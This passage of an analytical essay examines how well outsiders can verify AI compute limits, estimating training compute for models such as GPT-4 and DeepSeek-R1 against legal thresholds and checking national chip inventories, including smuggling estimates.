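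The two drafts differ more in their procedures than in their numbers. In the book's treaty, a 15-member council approves challenge inspections by majority vote, so a suspected country could not block one by itself. But a developer that reports a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. MIRI's later draft requires explicit approval, which gives inspectors a record of every lawful run to compare with what they find.

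Another draft treaty, for a global compute cap, would ban systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. These thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, so the tolerable error factor is about 32. If developers had to declare everything in between, even Epoch AI's least precise class of estimates, with an error factor of 31, would be accurate enough to recognise an undeclared run at the 10^24 limit. But the draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and doesn't specify how to count the 16-bit and 8-bit operations that modern training mostly uses. A dispute over the conversion could matter more than the measurement error on a declared run.

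The physicist Anthony Aguirre would cap both the compute used to train a model and how fast the finished system may run. Satellite images of a data centre cannot show how fast any one system inside runs, so the second cap needs measurements on the chips or the network. According to the comparison of eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, Aguirre's includes chip registries, limits built into hardware and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, but no method of finding hidden sites.

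Satellite monitoring would work better with a much higher limit. If an agreement banned only runs above 10^27 FLOP, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to reach the limit and 100,000 would need 117 days, on the assumptions in MIRI's appendix. Anyone trying to cheat quickly would have to build a cluster that is hard to hide. But the largest developers might then train lawfully just below the limit, and distinguishing a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP from one of 2 × 10^27 requires estimates accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, estimates accurate to within a factor of 10 are enough to expose a run of 10^26, which is a hundred times the limit, but a small hidden cluster can seriously harm the agreement.

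A limit relative to the frontier, such as half the compute of the largest existing model, would be harder to police from outside than a fixed limit, because the verifier would need to estimate the compute of both the suspect model and the model that sets the standard. If each estimate had an independent error factor of 3, their ratio would have an error factor of about 4.7.

### Algorithmic progress

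A fixed limit also allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite research by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threefold error in a compute estimate is equivalent to one year of progress.

After four years, training a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 1/81 as much compute. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone may keep unmonitored, could then train it in nine days instead of two years. After a little over four years, training it would take less than 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, and would need no approval.

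The rate is uncertain, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to the same research. If progress cut the necessary compute sixfold each year, a factor-of-three error would equal about seven months of progress, and the hundredfold gap would last about two and a half years. If it cut compute tenfold each year, the error would equal less than six months and the gap would last two years.

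Verifiers could respond by lowering the limits, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that updates to thresholds tend to lag behind advances in algorithms. MIRI's draft allows the head of its technical body to change a limit immediately, but the change needs the Executive Council's approval to last beyond 30 days. If the limit were 10^23 FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed it in only 28 hours, and clusters of that size are hard to find by satellite.

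*How to Catch a GPU* defines a policy's enforcement breaking point as the level at which the policy stops working, and argues that the search for hidden sites reaches that point first. Chip tracking and the monitoring of declared sites hold up better because they deal with individual chips, no matter how few a violation requires. If every new chip went into a monitored facility, verifiers would need to search only for chips that had disappeared before the agreement began.

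The draft would ban research that makes training much more efficient, so that such advances don't undermine the limit. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the draft, also combines a training limit with restrictions on research that would weaken it. Estimates of compute offer little help in enforcing such a ban. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, checking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. They think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, though they concede that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary hardware could escape notice. If the ban failed, the limit would no longer keep people safe, even if accurate measurements of training compute showed that developers were complying with it.

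### Whether precision matters when the limit is a guess

Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model. They use compute as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. One could conclude that verifiers don't need to measure compute very precisely. If the dangerous level is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, adding an independent measurement error of a factor of three raises the combined uncertainty only to a factor of about 13. The draft also schedules its review conferences three years apart, long enough for algorithmic progress to increase the effective compute allowed under an unrevised limit by a factor of 27.

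This is a good argument against spending long choosing between a limit of 10^24 and one of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It is weaker once the limit is set, because a party knows its own compute and can exploit a known margin. With an error factor of 3 and an alarm line at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a run at twice the limit has a 73% chance of being estimated below the line. Uncertainty about what level of compute is dangerous gives no party a comparable advantage over the others.

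That advantage could matter, because at the draft's rate of progress, three times the compute is equivalent to a year of better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The comparison is loose, since growth in compute also contributes to that lead, but a threefold margin may exceed the American lead even though it looks small next to the uncertainty about danger.

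If a developer stops at 9 × 10^23 FLOP and an outside estimate comes out at 3.5 × 10^24, accusing it of exceeding the 10^24 limit is false whether the truly dangerous level is 10^23 or 10^27. The draft directs parties to assume that any unauthorised development in breach of its training limits is aimed at superintelligence, and it allows them to respond to credible evidence of such a project with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware.

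## One training run: GPT-4 and later closed models against legal thresholds

To accuse a developer of exceeding a limit, a verifier needs a compute figure for a specific training run. OpenAI has not confirmed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Outsiders can still estimate a run's compute from the model's size and training data, from the hardware used and how long it ran, or from the model's test scores. The arithmetic is easy, but developers of closed models rarely publish the inputs.

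### Counting the operations

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that make it up, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model makes a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter. A backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

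Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which the formula converts to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared this estimate with a detailed count that included the extra work of processing long texts. The detailed count was 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 7% higher.

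Errors in these estimates come from the inputs to the formula. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that GPT-4 uses roughly one in eight of its parameters and that Kimi K2, a more recent open-weight model, uses roughly one in thirty. An analyst who knew Kimi K2's total size but assumed GPT-4's ratio would overestimate its compute nearly fourfold.

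Estimates can also be wrong when a model trains on the same data more than once. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes an unnamed model that made 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens. Anyone who knew the size of the dataset but assumed a single pass would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

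### Multiplying up the hardware

The hardware method uses the same multiplication as the earlier H100 examples. For GPT-4, secondhand reports suggest about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each with a peak of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If the run lasted 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 35% utilisation, the total would be:

25,000 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

The 90-day duration and 35% utilisation are plausible but unconfirmed. Erben and colleagues say that leading training runs usually last two to four months, and they give a range of 20–60% for utilisation. Two months at 20% would give about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and four months at 60% would give 4.7 × 10^25. So even if the reports are right about the chips, the result could fall on either side of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

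Other inputs may also be guesses. For ImageGPT, a 2020 model, Epoch AI knew the type of chip and the approximate chip-days but had to assume the number format and the utilisation. An outsider may know the size of a company's cluster without knowing how much of it was used for a particular model.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because that avoids guessing utilisation. The choice of method matters less than the quality of the inputs. The two methods give similar results when developers disclose everything, and Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which the results differed by at most a factor of two even when analysts had to guess some inputs.

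### Working backwards from test scores

If a developer reveals neither the model's size nor its hardware, an analyst can estimate its training compute from its test scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute and finds the compute that matches the closed model's score. It then takes the median across all the tests.

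Estimating compute from performance scores works only if the models being compared turn compute into performance about equally well. A developer with better data or algorithms will seem to have used more compute than it did, so the method is most likely to raise false alarms about the most efficient developers. A developer could also hide its compute use by publishing poor scores or none at all.

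Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it already knew and estimating them from the others:

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
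| Whole Llama 3 family: smallest model | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Whole Llama 3 family: middle model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Whole Llama 3 family: largest model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. A verifier that flagged estimates above 10^25 FLOP would have caught the largest Llama both times, but it would also have raised false alarms in two of the five tests on models below that threshold. Seven tests are too few to establish a rate. They also involve only models whose compute is public, whereas a verifier would use the method on developers that keep theirs secret.

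A better test would compare outside estimates of closed models' training compute with figures that the developers later confirmed. No such comparison appears to exist. The European Commission could make one privately, since it can demand information from developers and must protect their trade secrets. It could then publish the average error without revealing any company's figures.

### How uncertain is GPT-4?

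Epoch AI classifies its compute estimates as Confident, Likely or Speculative, with error factors of 3, 10 and about 31 respectively. An estimate is usually Speculative when even the hardware and training time are known only as credible ranges. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate.

With an error factor of 31, the estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 has a 90% interval from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That range includes the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft agreement, the EU's 10^25 threshold and the 10^26 threshold in two American state laws, so GPT-4 could be anywhere from below all three to above all three.

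*Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, also classes GPT-4 as Speculative but gives it a much narrower 90% interval, from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, or an error factor of about 2.3. This interval lies above 10^24 and below 10^26, so only the 10^25 threshold is in doubt. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-4 exceeded 10^25 is about 90% using the narrow interval and 63% using the wide one. The chance that it exceeded 10^26 is about 0.1% using the narrow interval and 22% using the wide one.

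The narrow interval is reasonable if the secondhand reports are roughly right, but OpenAI has not verified them. The wide interval seems too wide for GPT-4's compute. At 35% utilisation, 25,000 A100s would take about seven years to perform 6 × 10^26 FLOP and about three days to perform 6 × 10^23. The reports would have to be very wrong about the hardware for the true figure to be near either end. The real error factor is probably closer to 2.3 than to 31, although nobody outside OpenAI can show that.

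Epoch AI's labels aren't always consistent either. Epoch AI classes ByteDance's Doubao-pro as Speculative in its database because the figures for the model's size and training data come from unconfirmed reports, but marks the same estimate "high-precision" in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. A verifier who relied on the "high-precision" label would set the level at which to raise an alarm far too low.

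An error in the GPT-4 estimate would also affect estimates of other models. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate. Epoch AI rounded this up to 10^25 because Inflection had already used that much on a weaker model. If GPT-4 took twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, Inflection-2.5 took about 1.7 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-2 also relies partly on a comparison with GPT-4.

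### What disclosure makes possible

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is much easier to compare with legal thresholds. When Erben and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. It made R1 by training its V3 model further, so R1's total training compute includes the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train V3.

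If the further training took 10^24 FLOP, the total for R1 is about 4 × 10^24. The total would be 3 × 10^24 if that stage took almost nothing, and 6 × 10^24 if it took three times as much as assumed. All three totals are between 10^24 and 10^25. The range corresponds to an error factor of about 1.4, if the figure for V3 is right.

The hardware offers a rough check on that figure. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. At 40% utilisation they would need about six weeks to perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is plausible for a run of this size. But the number of chips also comes from DeepSeek, so this check would not expose a false disclosure.

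### The closed models of 2026

The newest closed models may have no public estimate of training compute. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had an estimate of training compute. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa chose the systems himself and does not claim they are a full census. He took his compute figures largely from Epoch AI's data, so the audit mostly shows where that data has gaps.

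The missing estimates are for the developers that disclose least, the ones a verifier most needs to check. If the sample were representative, only 8 of 27 closed systems would have an estimate. With that coverage, the chance of detecting a run at twice a limit would fall from 27% to about 8%, even if each estimate had an error factor of 3.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable new models in 2023 but had compute figures for only 44 of them. Epoch's database also leaves out any model the developer never announced, so a secret training run would not appear even as an entry with a missing compute figure.

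No training compute estimate for a closed 2026 model seems to have appeared since Costa's audit. In late November 2026, the ten latest items in Epoch AI's *Publications* included a test of two new closed models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work tasks, but none estimated the training compute of either model.

One informal guess comes from a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, who suggests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model might have 10 trillion parameters, perhaps 800 billion of them active, based on the memory of the chips the company probably uses. Even if this guess is exactly right, it doesn't show whether the model crossed 10^26 FLOP, because the amount of training data is unknown. With 800 billion active parameters, training on 20 trillion tokens would take just under 10^26 FLOP, and training on 100 trillion would take almost 5 × 10^26.

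A model's name is also a poor guide to its training compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before it, but GPT-5 did not follow this pattern, which would have required about 10^27 FLOP of initial training.

A company's spending gives only a very high ceiling on the compute used in a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would buy about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 70 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Much of the money presumably went on serving customers and on experiments, and the total doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on any one model.

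### Reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software adjusts the model's parameters based on how well it did. This second stage makes all three methods less accurate.

Someone counting operations would need to know how much text the model generated for its own training. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10 and discards the rest. The developer must count the compute used to generate all 100 if the data is not public. At two operations per parameter for each token generated and six for each token used in training, generating the samples takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. An analyst who saw only the final training data would miss more than three-quarters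 of the total.

Test scores are an unreliable guide to the training compute of reasoning models, because these models also use extra compute when they answer questions, which can raise their scores without more training. Epoch AI therefore gives no specific estimate for OpenAI's o1 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lists both as above 10^25 FLOP because they probably build on models of that scale and their developers had enough hardware.

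Hardware records can also be misleading. Erben and colleagues point out that when a chip runs 16-bit training and 8-bit text generation at once, its utilisation figure does not distinguish between them. It is then unclear which of the chip's two peak speeds to use in the calculation.

Later training does not always add much to a model's total compute. The research institute AllenAI made Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, by further training an existing one. Erben and colleagues calculate that one stage, which taught the model to prefer more useful answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the original model had taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 80,000 times as much.

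Reinforcement learning could use much more compute. Suppose outsiders know that a developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining. If reinforcement learning added a tenth of that, the total would be 8.8 × 10^25, but if it used as much compute as pretraining, the total would be 1.6 × 10^26. Whether the model crossed 10^26 would then depend on reinforcement learning, which the developer may never have described.

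### Thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the developer has two weeks after meeting the threshold to notify the Commission's AI Office.

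California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds for frontier AI at 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the Biden administration chose the same figure for its AI Diffusion Framework. Like the EU's threshold, those in the two state laws trigger extra duties but do not forbid larger runs.

The table compares several models with both thresholds. The range for Grok-3, another xAI model, assumes an error factor of 3 because Epoch AI labels the estimate "Confident" in its database.

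| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Plausible range (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4, narrow interval | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
| GPT-4, Speculative class | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes, narrowly at the low end | Probably not |
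| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Unclear |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes |

The compute range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Anthropic's comments that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Outsiders can firmly establish whether a model crosses a threshold when its compute is far from that threshold, as Grok-3's is from 10^25 FLOP, or when the developer has published the details, as Meta did.

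Many models are close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were at or above it and gave compute figures for 25 of them. Fourteen of those figures are 3 × 10^25 or lower, so an error factor of 3 would make it uncertain whether each of those models exceeds the threshold, although published details narrow the error for some. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out.

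### The accuracy that regulators expect

The European Commission expects far more accuracy from developers. They may estimate training compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A model reported at 10^25 FLOP could therefore have taken between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training ends.

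If the margin is a 90% interval, it corresponds to an error factor of about 1.4. A verifier with a figure that accurate would have a 96% chance of detecting a run at twice the threshold, compared with 27% using an estimate in Epoch AI's best class.

An outsider's estimate could miss the Commission's standard even if utilisation were the only unknown. In two of the annex's examples, the Commission used published chip-hours and assumed 50% utilisation. If utilisation were actually 30%, the low end of Epoch AI's typical range, the true compute would be 40% below the estimate. The developer can avoid this error by checking its own logs.

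Outsiders and developers may also be measuring different things. The Commission's total includes fine-tuning, which Epoch AI records separately. It leaves out failed experiments, the training of separate reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning), and the training of a "teacher" model used to produce a smaller one. The last exclusion leaves open the loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos identified.

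The 30% margin also depends on the developer's honesty. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on hardware records and cross-check them against an operation count. Hardware records reveal less about a model's design than its size and training data do. With 100,000 chips, something fails about every half hour, so they suggest that regulators accept averages instead of logs from every chip.

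Outside estimates can still help regulators decide whom to question. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer for its training records, and even an estimate as rough as the one for GPT-4 could prompt that request.

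## A country's chip stock against its declared inventory

Outsiders usually know more about a country's chip stock than about any one training run, because the companies that sell chips publish their revenue. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, half the error factor of Epoch's best class of model estimates. These intervals are still far too wide to reveal a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips in a large country's total.

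### Counting the world's chips

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power and reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Epoch AI's analysts split this revenue between chip models using executives' comments to investors, then divide each part by an estimated price, according to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's sales database. The result depends heavily on the price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), which comes to 4.2 million chips at an average of $30,000 each, but 5 million at $25,000.

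Epoch AI's model can be checked against shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined count was only 2% too low, but it undercounted Blackwells, which are about two and a half times as powerful as H100s. If Huang's round numbers are right, the model underestimated total computing power by roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents.

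Other companies disclose less. AMD reports AI chips and ordinary server processors together, so Epoch AI has to estimate the AI share, which it put at 25–40% for one quarter of 2025. Google buys its own chips, called TPUs, through the chip designer Broadcom. To count them, Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue and divides it by a price per chip, estimated from the production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%, so the margin alone can change the count by a factor of 1.4.

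Epoch AI first used satellite images and company statements about two large sites to estimate that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. In its January 2026 data, it said it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. In February, Amazon said it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records the correction, which removed the equivalent of more than 700,000 H100s. An earlier correction had raised the estimate of Google's computing power by 36%, mainly because Google had switched to newer chips sooner than Epoch AI had assumed.

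Huawei's production is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI prefers the higher one and gives a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, an error factor of only about 1.2. This looks too narrow given that its sources differ fourfold, and Epoch AI itself describes its intervals for Huawei's unit counts as "relatively unprincipled" in its data notes.

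In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later raised this to about 20 million for the end of 2025, after sales of more than 10 million that year. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Extrapolating that growth through 2026 gives a stock of about 36 million at the end of September and about 45 million at the end of the year. Recent shipments make these figures plausible, since Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone.

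These totals leave out several smaller chip designers, whose products Epoch AI thinks make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Ten percent of 45 million H100-equivalents is 4.5 million, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

### From the world total to owners and users

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each company owns by dividing the world total among them. Its *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, then uses analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending to work out each one's share. Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, for example, is estimated at about 21%. Each company's estimate is therefore affected by any error in the world total as well as any error in its share.

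Estimating who uses the chips is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, while Google and Meta divide their own chips among AI research, other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following figures for the end of 2025. The error factors come from the width of each interval.

| Developer | Chips used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Error factor (k) |
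|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 1.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 1.1 |

The error is smallest for SpaceXAI, which owns most of its chips and keeps nearly all of those in two large data centres. OpenAI has disclosed its electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but how many chips that can power depends on which chip models it uses. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips follow the mix Nvidia was selling earlier, allowing time for installation (*AI Chip Users Documentation*).

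A company that discloses more can be much easier to measure. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told American regulators how many chips it had at the end of 2024 and reported its power capacity every quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000, which is an error factor of 1.03. Including chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on raises the estimate to 852,000. That increase is larger than the stated error, so an inventory agreement would have to specify whether chips count before they are switched on.

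### From companies to countries

A country's stock could mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own or the chips its companies use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, wherever the customer is, and does not estimate which country the chips are in. Since October 2026, Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate national shares. It finds that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

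A country's companies can rent chips that would not appear in its customs records or its inventory. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the maximum that Chinese companies might be renting to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies may know the actual amount, but they do not publish it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs to require cloud companies to identify their customers, or adopt a similar rule, to enforce its existing policies.

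Resale and delivery delays also make chips harder to locate. Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that builds the chips into servers and resells them. Weeks or months can pass before the chips are in use. At the average pace of sales in 2025, a one-month delay would leave more than 800,000 H100-equivalents in transit worldwide. A state that wanted to hide chips could claim that some of the missing ones were still in transit.

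Old chips add little to the world total, and Epoch AI does not subtract retired ones. The roughly 700,000 A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 are equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of the world stock at the end of 2025. But old chips could matter more for a country's inventory, because owners could report them as scrapped and secretly keep them. If owners did this with 5% of those A100s, they would have a cluster equivalent to 11,000 H100s.

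Even an exact count of chips can leave doubt about their combined computing power. Published specifications for Huawei's 910B differ, so 400,000 of these chips could equal anywhere from about 113,000 to 162,000 H100s. A state could declare the right number of chips and still pick the specification that gives the lowest total. An agreement could prevent this by fixing a conversion rate for each chip model, or by letting inspectors test a few chips.

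Estimates of China's stock have most of these problems. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 China had about 400,000 H100-equivalents of officially purchased Nvidia chips, about 700,000 from Huawei and a small number from Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. MIRI's draft gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million for smuggled H100s alone, which is wider in relative terms. Even if analysts knew the number of other chips exactly, at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's interval for smuggling would put China's total between about 1.5 and 2.8 million.

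### Estimating what smugglers hide

Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling by first adding up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusts for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%. Dividing 300,000 by those rates would give 375,000 to 3 million, before any adjustment for false allegations. The assumed detection rate, which draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, therefore affects the estimate more than the evidence about particular cases does.

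In the other method, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that buyers obtain without a dealer. It estimates that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024. The two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and a weighted blend gives 660,000.

Earlier estimates were somewhat lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. It also described 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied that sellers had about 100,000 H100s in stock, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

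The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's dealer method takes its structure and several of its numbers from CNAS. An error in the assumed sales per dealer would affect all three.

Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the whole difference were smuggled chips, in the same mix as in the largest American indictment, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This check works only because one of the two customs services recorded the goods, and a government hiding chips from inspectors could stop publishing such figures.

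### A million declared chips

Suppose a state declares 1 million H100-equivalents. An analyst knows the world total to within a factor of 1.2 and the state's share to within a factor of 1.3, and can correct for resale, smuggling and retired chips to within another factor of 1.3. If these errors are independent, the estimate of the state's stock has an error factor of about 1.5, which would be a good result for a country like China.

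With a k of 1.5, a verifier that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when a state holds exactly what it declares must set its alarm line at 1.5 million chips. If the state also has 10,000 hidden chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5% to 5.4%. The table shows the chance of an alarm for larger hidden stocks and more accurate estimates, with the false-alarm rate kept at 5%.

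| Chips hidden beyond the declared million | k = 1.5 | k = 1.2 | k = 1.05 | k = 1.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.4% | 6% | 10% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 22% | 94% | over 99% |
| 200,000 | 18% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 500,000 | 50% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1,250,000 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

To detect 10,000 hidden chips reliably, the estimate would have to be accurate to within 0.5%. With a k of 1.5, a verifier that lowered the alarm line to 1 million would detect them 52% of the time, but would also accuse an honest state 50% of the time.

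The error applies to the whole stock, so with a k of 1.5 the 90% interval around 1 million chips is as wide as 83 clusters of 10,000 chips. The number of chips needed for a forbidden training run does not grow with the state's lawful stock, so if the state doubled its declared stock to 2 million, the verifier would need an error of a quarter of a per cent to find the same hidden cluster. Nuclear material accounting has a similar problem at large plants. With world sales growing 2.5-fold a year, estimates would have to become more accurate every year to remain equally useful.

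A state could also read Epoch AI's estimate before declaring its chips. With a k of 1.5, the estimate has an even chance of being too low, and when it is, the typical shortfall is about 15%. A state with 1 million chips and a published estimate of 850,000 could declare 850,000 and hide the other 150,000, and the two figures would match. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on verified Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque, so a declared inventory that matched such data would be little evidence that it was complete.

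Analysts could make this harder by keeping their estimates secret until the state declared its inventory. But that would conflict with the main advantage of open-source work, which is that anyone can inspect it.

### What a rough total can establish

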